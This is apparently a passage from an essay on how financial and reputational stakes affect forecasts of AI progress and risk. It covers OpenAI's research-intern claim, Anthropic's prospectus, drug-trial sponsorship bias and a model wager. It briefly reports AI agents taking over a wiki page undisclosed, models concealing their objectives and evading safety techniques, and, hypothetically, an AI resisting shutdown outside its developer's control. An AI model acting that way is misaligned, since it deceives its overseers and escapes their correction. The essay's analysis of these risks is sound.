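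Inside knowledge is another explanation, because staff who have already used next year's model ought to expect more from next year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports a late-2025 survey in which the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, and earlier models had together solved three, so GPT-5.2's five was a smaller step than the percentages suggest. Still, anyone who had seen GPT-5.2 early would have given a higher and more accurate forecast than the panel.

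To separate these explanations, a researcher would need forecasts people made before they joined a company, and a few happen to exist. Besiroglu conceded in 2023 that he had expected too little from AI, before he cofounded Mechanize in 2025. One would expect that order from self-selection, though his shares could still affect what he concludes from later evidence.

Surveys are also likely to miss the people with the most money at stake. About 2,200 invitations to the Chicago Fed survey went to industry staff, some of them duplicates, and 30 people finished it. The survey took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour, which may be too little to attract an engineer whose shares are worth millions.

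### OpenAI's research intern

Companies also make forecasts in their own name. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reported a livestream in which OpenAI's chief executive forecast an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. The Information noted how specific the prediction was and attributed it to Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist.

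On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result.

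Litt also judged his own wager, but ruling that AI had succeeded would cost him money, whereas OpenAI had a strong incentive to rule in its own favour. The definition also includes no success rate, so a system that completes a fifth of such tasks and one that completes nine-tenths could both qualify.

Much of the published evidence measures how heavily OpenAI's researchers use AI agents. By mid-August the agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at list prices. An agent that runs all night and produces nothing useful adds to both figures. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly notes that the 3.1 figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

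Success rates are a closer measure of the goal. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them. Excluding cases with uncertain outcomes, success generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, somebody had to step in at least once. An intern may need that much help, and the definition allows for human direction, but a reader who hears only that OpenAI has an automated research intern would probably imagine something more independent.

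OpenAI was open about some of this. It called its measurements preliminary and said that AI progress as a whole probably wouldn't keep pace with them. It also published figures that make its safeguards look less effective at slowing research, which a company interested only in looking careful would have left out. In August, new security rules cut the computing used for one kind of training on its Astra models by 59% in a week, but researchers moved to other models, and their extra use there offset about 85% of the drop.

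Companies also decide what not to publish. Fortune (2026) reported that in the days before the announcement, evidence emerged that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed the takeover.

OpenAI's second date, March 2028, is both a forecast and a target. Litt couldn't speed up or delay AI progress in mathematics, but OpenAI can spend more on automating research if it falls behind. Its public commitment may affect its conduct as well as its judgment, because slowing down for safety would mean missing a date it has announced. OpenAI says it will slow or stop if the risk becomes unacceptable, and it paused some training for two weeks this summer. That pause didn't make it miss its September goal, so nobody has yet seen it choose between safety and an announced date.

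### Claude's share of Anthropic's code

In the prospectus it filed in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024 (Montoro, 2026, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*). Anthropic does not specify what counts as a contribution. The company expects AI to speed up progress drastically and soon (Europa Press, 2026, *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic*).

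METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. Both this estimate and the 45-fold increase in code could be right, because AI produces code easily, but research also depends on computing power, good ideas and waiting for experiments to finish. An investor who saw only the code figure would greatly overestimate how fast the company is moving.

Journalists can also overstate claims when they repeat them. EFE reported in *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026) that Claude now independently does 26% of the work of developing new models. Anthropic had estimated in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led 26% of that work under human supervision. The estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

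A prospectus is in one respect a better source than a blog post, because investors can sue a company over false statements in it. The risk of a lawsuit encourages companies to get the numbers right, but also to list every danger anyone can think of, since an investor who has read the warning will find it harder to sue. Anthropic's section on risk takes up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. A chart in Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's section at 69,800 words. The same section for Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker that few people see as a threat to humanity, ran to 50,400 words, so length alone shows little about danger.

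*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended. It adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

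### Charges of hype and of denial

Some critics think companies exaggerate the danger of AI to advertise how powerful it is. Rentier Digital accuses Anthropic of this over a paper on AI that builds AI, calling the paper's warnings a "product catalog". In the paper, Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model made code run 52 times faster, while a competent engineer needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Critics often add that safety rules would favor large companies, which can afford compliance more easily than small rivals.

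Anthropic could reply that nobody can warn about AI that improves itself without describing how well it does so, so the same description serves as both evidence and a sales pitch. The charge is also weaker because people with nothing to sell see some danger too. The median expert on the anonymous panel gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%, which is two to five times as high for a more extreme event. Exaggeration would explain the gap, but so would inside knowledge, or the fact that people who founded a company to make AI safe were unusually worried to begin with.

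Anthropic, which warns about the dangers of AI, has also lost business over limits on how its models are used. It refused to let the US government use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using them. The dispute was over how people use AI and had little to do with extinction, so it is only modest evidence that the company means what it says about extinction.

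Other critics think the same prospectus understates the risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic wants to sound like a normal company and so plays down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He notes that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, while Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that improves itself. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus covers risks to shareholders but says little about risks to everyone else.

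Chakravorti's complaint is mostly about the purpose of a prospectus, since the law requires companies to describe risks to the investment. Mowshowitz's complaint is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic's tone does vary with its audience. Ortutay reports that Amodei warned in September that AI could be capable, within six to twelve months, of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. A person can express the same belief differently to voters and to shareholders, but this means that neither version is a reliable guide to what Amodei thinks privately.

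Both charges can be true of the same company. It gains if people believe its AI is extremely powerful and if they believe it has the AI under control. Such a company would talk freely about AI in general, or about future systems, and say less about its own accidents. The undisclosed wiki incident fits this pattern, although OpenAI has publicly described other incidents, including the one that led it to pause training.

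People who warn about AI for a living also have interests at stake. A safety researcher's job and a funder's reputation both depend on others believing that AI is dangerous. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for the Chicago Fed survey and helped pay for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. A researcher who hopes for another grant has some reason not to conclude that the risk is negligible.

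The results haven't favoured the funder much, however. The panel expects slower progress than the companies' leaders do, and the median sceptic's risk estimate in the institute's adversarial collaboration was 0.12%. Many safety researchers could also earn more by building AI, so their financial incentives probably point the other way. Their commitment is a greater worry than money, since someone who has spent ten years preparing for a danger would have to admit a large mistake if the danger turned out to be small. Sceptics who sell books and lectures about AI hype are in the same position.

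Anthropic has tried to solve part of this problem by giving some power to people with no money at stake. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust whose "financially disinterested" members can elect a majority of the board. But the company wants trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, and experts usually have public positions to defend even when they have no financial stake.

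### People whose stake changed

If a financial stake distorts judgment, a person's views should shift when the stake appears or disappears. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would let former staff keep such shares. His median date for AGI moved from 2050 to 2029 before he joined OpenAI and held any of its shares, and it was 2028 a year after he left. His forecast shows no sign of having changed with his financial stake, though he may be unusual, as few people give up that much.

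Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in May 2023. He wrote on Twitter that he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google. He had once thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. By his account, he changed his mind while still working there and felt freer to discuss it after he left. Anyone judging his views from his public statements as an employee would have missed the change.

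Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, described something closer to distortion. In an August 2023 essay on the psychology of researchers who confront catastrophic risks, he wrote that he had found the risks emotionally hard to accept because doing so meant questioning the value of his own work. He had known the arguments for years without taking them seriously enough. His account has little to do with money and is consistent with people protecting a picture of themselves as doing good.

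Such testimony shows that a researcher can experience this reluctance, but it is weak evidence of how common it is or how much it matters. Tetlock's experts misremembered their own earlier probabilities, and people who have changed their minds may also misremember their reasons. Someone who now thinks the danger is serious needs to explain why they once didn't, and bias is an easy explanation. But there was less evidence in 2018, so a researcher who gave a low risk estimate then and a high one after GPT-4 may have followed Bayes' rule both times.

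The public also hears from an unrepresentative group of people. A researcher who joined an AI company, gradually became less worried and was wrong to do so has no reason to write an essay about it, and may not have noticed. A few famous confessions don't show how common reluctance is, because newspapers would report them whether it had affected half of all AI researchers or one in fifty. People who change their minds in public also acquire new stakes. Bengio now leads LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI, and Kokotajlo leads a group known for its warnings, so both would lose something by going back to their old views.

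### Sponsored drug trials

Medicine has much better evidence on whether funding affects conclusions, because companies and independent researchers test similar drugs in large numbers. The 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 studies of the question. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that a treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. At that second ratio, if 60% of independent trials reached a favourable conclusion about a drug, about 80% of sponsored trials would. Sponsored studies' conclusions also agreed less well with their own results.

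The reviewers found that sponsored trials were about as good as the others on standard measures of quality, and better at hiding from patients and doctors who was receiving which treatment. Companies can still influence the published findings before a trial, by comparing their drug with a weak rival or an unsuitable dose of one, and afterward, by choosing which results to publish. OpenAI made a similar choice in reporting agent-workdays.

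In 2006, Stephan Heres and colleagues looked at trials that compared one newer antipsychotic drug directly with another. The outcome favoured the sponsor's drug in 90% of them. Depending on who paid, olanzapine beat risperidone, risperidone beat quetiapine, and quetiapine beat olanzapine. The drugs can't all be better than one another, so another kind of self-selection, in which companies sponsor drugs that are more likely to work, doesn't explain the results.

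In an invented example, independent trials reach a favourable conclusion on 80% of drugs that work and 40% of drugs that don't, while sponsored trials do so on 95% and 65%. If half of all drugs work, that gives the 60% and 80% above. A favourable result is weaker evidence that the drug works if the trial was sponsored, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 instead of 2. But sponsored trials give stronger evidence when the result is unfavourable, which is seven times as likely if the drug doesn't work, compared with three times as likely in an independent trial.

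No such set of matched trials exists for AI companies, so the size of the discount is unknown, but the same reasoning applies. OpenAI's announcement that it had met its own goal is like a favourable sponsored trial, and should change a reader's view a little. Its admission that computing moved to other models when the new rules arrived is more like an unfavourable one. Warnings of catastrophe are harder to classify. Anthropic's statement that its models can conceal their objectives is strong evidence if it drives customers away, but much weaker if customers take it as proof of how clever the models are.

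## Methods for keeping a public position open to revision

Readers can discount a claim made by someone with a stake in it, and the person who made the claim can try to stay open to being wrong. Psychologists and economists have tested several ways to stay open. Almost none of the tests involved AI or well-known commentators, so applying the results to a bet on AI takes some guesswork.

### Deciding in advance what a result would mean

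People find it harder to explain a result away if they decided what it would mean before they saw it. In *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, Ebersole (2019) tested this idea in seven studies. In the first two, people rated their verbal ability and took a hard anagram test. Some predicted their scores before the test, and others reported a prediction only afterwards. The early predictions were further from the actual scores, and the people who made them changed their view of their verbal ability more.

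Hindsight probably explains the difference. Someone who already knows their score tends to think they expected something like it, so they learn little from it. Ebersole also tested whether the result came from people misremembering how they first rated their ability, and found that it did not.

How far people revised also depended on how good a test they thought the anagrams were, so anyone with a bad score can avoid revising by deciding that anagrams don't measure much. In the last study, people committed to an evaluation of new scientific studies before they knew the results. Their evaluations no longer followed their earlier beliefs, and they revised those beliefs more. But a larger revision isn't always more accurate. One anagram test is modest evidence about verbal ability, and some people may have over-reacted to it.

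These results seem to conflict with Falk and Zimmermann's pea experiment, in which people who wrote down a first estimate ended up less accurate. The results differ because of what people wrote down. In the pea experiment, they wrote down an answer, so accepting the hint meant giving up that answer. In Ebersole's last study, they wrote down how they would treat the evidence, so being consistent meant accepting a result they disliked. "AI will not do this before 2030" commits a forecaster to an answer, while "if AI does this by 2028, I will double my risk estimate" commits them to a way of treating the evidence.

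A promise can also help people avoid changing their minds. In *Staying true with the help of others*, the philosopher Leo Townsend discusses people who use promises this way, making themselves answerable to others so that they will stick to a belief when tempted to drop it.

### People plan to revise too little

An advance statement helps only if it describes the right response, and people often get that wrong. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) reports a study of 1,096 psychologists who estimated the probability that certain published findings were real. A year or more later, they saw the results of large experiments that had repeated the original studies. Some, chosen at random, had read the plans for these experiments beforehand and predicted how various results would change their minds.

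| Average probability that the finding was real | New evidence against it | New evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 63% | 68% |
| What those asked said they would conclude | 31% | 70% |
| What psychologists did conclude | 28% | 80% |
| What Bayes' rule required | 5% | 97% |

The psychologists revised their beliefs at least as much as they had predicted, but still too little. They made about 60% of the required revision when the evidence was unfavourable and about 40% when it was favourable. Holding them to their predictions would not have corrected this.

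The Bayesian figures assume that the new experiment tested exactly the same effect as the old one, so psychologists who doubted that had reason to update less. But even those who rated the new experiments as high in quality and very similar to the originals updated too little, ending at 17% on average when the Bayesian figure was 4%.

Loyalty to a position seems to explain little of the shortfall. Among psychologists who started from the same probability, those who wanted a finding to hold up one step more on a five-point scale gave final estimates only about two percentage points higher. Expertise in bias made no difference. But these people answered privately, and nearly always about somebody else's research, so we can learn little from the study about people defending their own claims. McDiarmid's main analyses also pool the psychologists who made predictions with those who didn't, so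 we can't tell from them whether predicting helped.

Imagining evidence is also harder than responding to it. Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, used two bags that held blue and orange balls in known proportions. A computer picked a bag by a virtual coin flip and drew a ball, and 450 people estimated the probability that it had come from each bag. On average, estimates were off by 7.2 percentage points among people who saw the ball first, 9.6 among those who answered in advance for both possible colours, and 11.2 among those who answered in advance for only one. Of 38 economists who forecast the outcome, only one expected answering in advance for both colours to make people less accurate.

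Considering both colours removed the harm when the bags mirrored each other, for example with 70% blue balls in one and 30% in the other. It did not help when one colour was stronger evidence than the other. If one bag is 30% blue and the other 95%, an orange ball is 14 times as likely to come from the first, while a blue ball is only about three times as likely to come from the second. People tended to treat the two colours as equally strong evidence.

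Evidence about AI danger is lopsided. An AI system that resisted shutdown for a month would be strong evidence of danger, while a month without such an event is weak evidence of safety. Someone who writes down in advance what each would mean will probably give the uneventful month too much weight or the incident too little.

One remedy is to write down how likely an event would be with and without a coming catastrophe, then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of catastrophe. None of these studies tested whether this works better than guessing that probability directly.

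A long statement may also do harm. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse*, a dissertation on sports forecasts, found that thinking about the details of a game before predicting the winner led people to give less weight to the information that mattered. This finding suggests that AI forecasters could reduce the risk by giving the main probability before the scenario.

### Answering to an audience

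Accountability means that people have to justify themselves to others, with consequences for doing it badly. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) write in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* that it sometimes makes people better judges of their own accuracy and more attentive to evidence against their views, but sometimes makes them defensive and more committed to a failing course of action.

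Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded in their review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience that is well informed, wants accuracy and has not revealed its own view. People who have already taken a position tend to look for ways to defend it. In a 1983 experiment by Tetlock, people judging a defendant's guilt in a criminal case usually gave too much weight to the evidence they read first. This bias disappeared among people who knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict, but not among those who found out afterward.

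Most AI commentators are in the less favourable situation, because they have already taken a position on progress and their followers' views are well known. In *Do the Right Thing*, advertising staff in a simulated meeting about an advertisement sometimes stressed the information that was acceptable to the people they answered to instead of the most accurate information. A commentator whose readers all expect AI to stall may do the same.

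Many commentators who have a firm view on AI progress have never given a risk estimate. Because danger is still an open question for them, this would be a good time to tell them that a mixed, well-informed panel will examine their reasons.

Organisations also have to choose between judging people's results and judging their reasoning. Tetlock and Mellers set out the case for each. Results depend partly on luck, and people judged on results alone may stay close to the consensus, insist that a failed forecast was only early, or manipulate the measure. When managers at Heinz could earn bonuses only if profits rose every year, they changed shipment dates to make profits rise. Judging reasoning, however, can become a ritual in which people work at looking rigorous.

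*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared accountability for accuracy with accountability for reasoning in the last year of the US intelligence forecasting tournament. The study gave 1,850 forecasters the same training, then randomly assigned each to one of three systems for ten months. One group was judged only on accuracy. Another was judged on its reasoning, with half of the score based on other forecasters' ratings of anonymized written justifications and half on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often. A third group was judged equally on accuracy and reasoning.

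The table shows the Brier score of each group's averaged forecasts (lower is better). The last column gives the probability that, if assigned to the right answer on every question, would earn the same score.

| What forecasters answered for | Score | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 63% |
| Accuracy and reasoning | 0.30 | 61% |
| Reasoning | 0.33 | 59% |
| Nothing | 0.41 | 55% |

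The last row comes from a separate group that Chang and colleagues did not consider well matched to the others. Its members had no training, but that probably doesn't explain their poor score, because untrained forecasters who were held accountable for accuracy did as well as trained ones. The group also got no feedback on its forecasts, which might explain the score. The differences among the other three groups are more trustworthy.

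In a forecasting tournament, forecasters held accountable for their reasoning were less accurate, but others improved their own forecasts after reading the justifications. This matters for AI because most people who read a commentator want to form their own view. Each forecaster in the tournament also got about three results a month. There are no such regular results for the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so for now an audience can judge an estimate of that risk only by its reasoning and by the forecaster's record on nearer questions.

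### Disclosing a stake

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly all conflict-of-interest policies rely on disclosure. An AI commentator who mentions owning shares in a chipmaker follows this practice. Readers can then discount the advice, and the commentator may feel obliged to be fair.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest can leave the people being advised worse off. Advisers helped others estimate quantities such as the value of a jar of coins, and earned more if those people guessed too high. Disclosing this could make advisers exaggerate more, and listeners did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adviser overstates a value by $4 when the conflict is undisclosed, and the listener believes all of it. If the adviser overstates it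 by $8 after disclosure and the listener subtracts $3, the listener is off by $5 instead of $4.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest can lead to more biased advice. Advisers may feel that listeners who have been warned can look after themselves, and they may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, describe experiments in which people felt pressure to follow advice that a disclosure had made them distrust, because rejecting it would look like an accusation.

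Later experiments produced results more favorable to disclosure, which reduced bias when listeners learned how good the earlier advice had been, when they could punish bad advice, and when advisers worked under a norm of putting patients first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made it unrealistically easy to see who was lying, because advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value and many gave figures outside it. In medicine, a doctor with a conflict of interest usually believes their own advice. Cain helped run the original experiments, so he is defending his own published position, but the objection is sound. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied advisers with reputations to protect and also concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse.

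Disclosure should therefore work better for some claims about AI than for others. If a company's founder says that a model scores 90% on a public test, others can run the test, and a founder caught exaggerating will lose credibility. Nobody can run such a test on the founder's estimate of the risk of catastrophe, whether it is 1% or 25%. Readers who know about the founder's shares have reason to be careful but don't know how far to adjust, and the founder may feel that disclosure has fulfilled their duty to be fair.

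### A model agreement

In an invented wager, Ada bets that AI progress will slow down and Ben bets that it will speed up. They start from METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate.

1. **Pace.** METR, or another body that the judges accept, estimates that some AI company is making progress at three times its historical rate by the end of 2027, and at five times by the end of 2028.
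2. **Danger.** By the end of 2028, an official investigation finds that an AI system kept running outside its developer's control for 30 days after the developer tried to stop it.
3. **Safeguards.** By the end of 2028, outside evaluators find a danger in a model that its developer had judged safe, and the developer delays the release.
4. **Money.** Each of the four questions has its own pot of $100, at odds midway between Ada's probability and Ben's.
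5. **Statements.** Before signing, each party gives a risk estimate, says how each result should change it, and says what losing would change about the safeguards they support.
6. **Judges.** Ada and Ben each name one judge, and those two choose a third. None of them works for either party or gets money from them.
7. **Interference.** If a government halts the training of advanced AI, both parties get their money back on the questions about pace.
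8. **Interests.** Each party lists any shares, salary or grants that depend on AI.

Unlike most existing wagers, this one covers danger and safeguards. The safeguards question is whether outside evaluation catches anything, since a bet on whether a law will pass would only test the parties' knowledge of politics. Using several dates also reduces the problem of arbitrary deadlines, which Tetlock and Mellers list among the objections to scoring forecasts. If progress reaches three times the old rate in 2028 instead of 2027, Ben loses one pot but may still win another.

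The clause on interference doesn't completely solve another problem they raise, that a warning can prevent the thing it predicts. If Ben's warnings lead companies to improve their security and no AI system escapes, Ben loses the pot on danger partly because people listened.

Suppose Ada thinks there is a 20% chance that progress will reach three times the historical rate by the end of 2027, and Ben thinks 60%. If they bet at the midpoint, 40%, Ben puts in $40 and Ada $60, and each expects to gain $20. If Ben exaggerated and said 80%, he would put in $50 and expect to gain only $10. He would do better by understating his belief, so both should give their numbers to the judges in sealed envelopes. Someone who moves their number too far toward the other's then risks having no bet.

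Ada also puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 1%. She thinks this pace of progress would be 60% likely if a catastrophe were coming and 20% likely if one were not. By Bayes' rule, her risk estimate should rise to about 3% if Ben wins the first pot and fall to about 0.5% if she does. She adds that at 3% she would support giving governments the legal power to block a dangerous model. Ben writes that if he loses on both questions about pace, he will stop citing short timelines as a reason for an immediate pause.

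Ada could also legitimately have written, like the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, that fast progress would hardly affect her risk estimate.

| Feature | Closest test | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Saying in advance how to treat the evidence | Ebersole; McDiarmid; Aina and colleagues | People revised more, but planned to revise too little and misjudged imagined evidence |
| Calculating from likelihoods | None | Untested |
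| Several dated questions | Chang and colleagues | Answering for results improved accuracy when results came every month |
| Questions on danger | The climate betting market | Bettors learned more and became slightly more concerned |
| Questions on safeguards | None | Untested |
| Independent judges of the result | None | Untested |
| A list of interests | Cain and colleagues; Cain and Banker | Sometimes increased bias; helped when listeners could catch and punish bad advice |

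None of these tests involved a public wager between people with reputations to protect, and nobody has tested the features together. The features might interfere with one another. For example, Ada's statement may help her treat the evidence fairly, but signing a public wager against Ben may make her more attached to her side.

A website that hosts wagers could test the effect of the statements in the fifth clause by randomly choosing which pairs have to write them, then privately asking everyone for new risk estimates after each result. To have a good chance of detecting an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation, about the size of the shift that arguing a case produced, the site would need roughly 250 people in each group. Far fewer well-known people than that have bet on AI, so the first test would have to rely mostly on ordinary forecasters.
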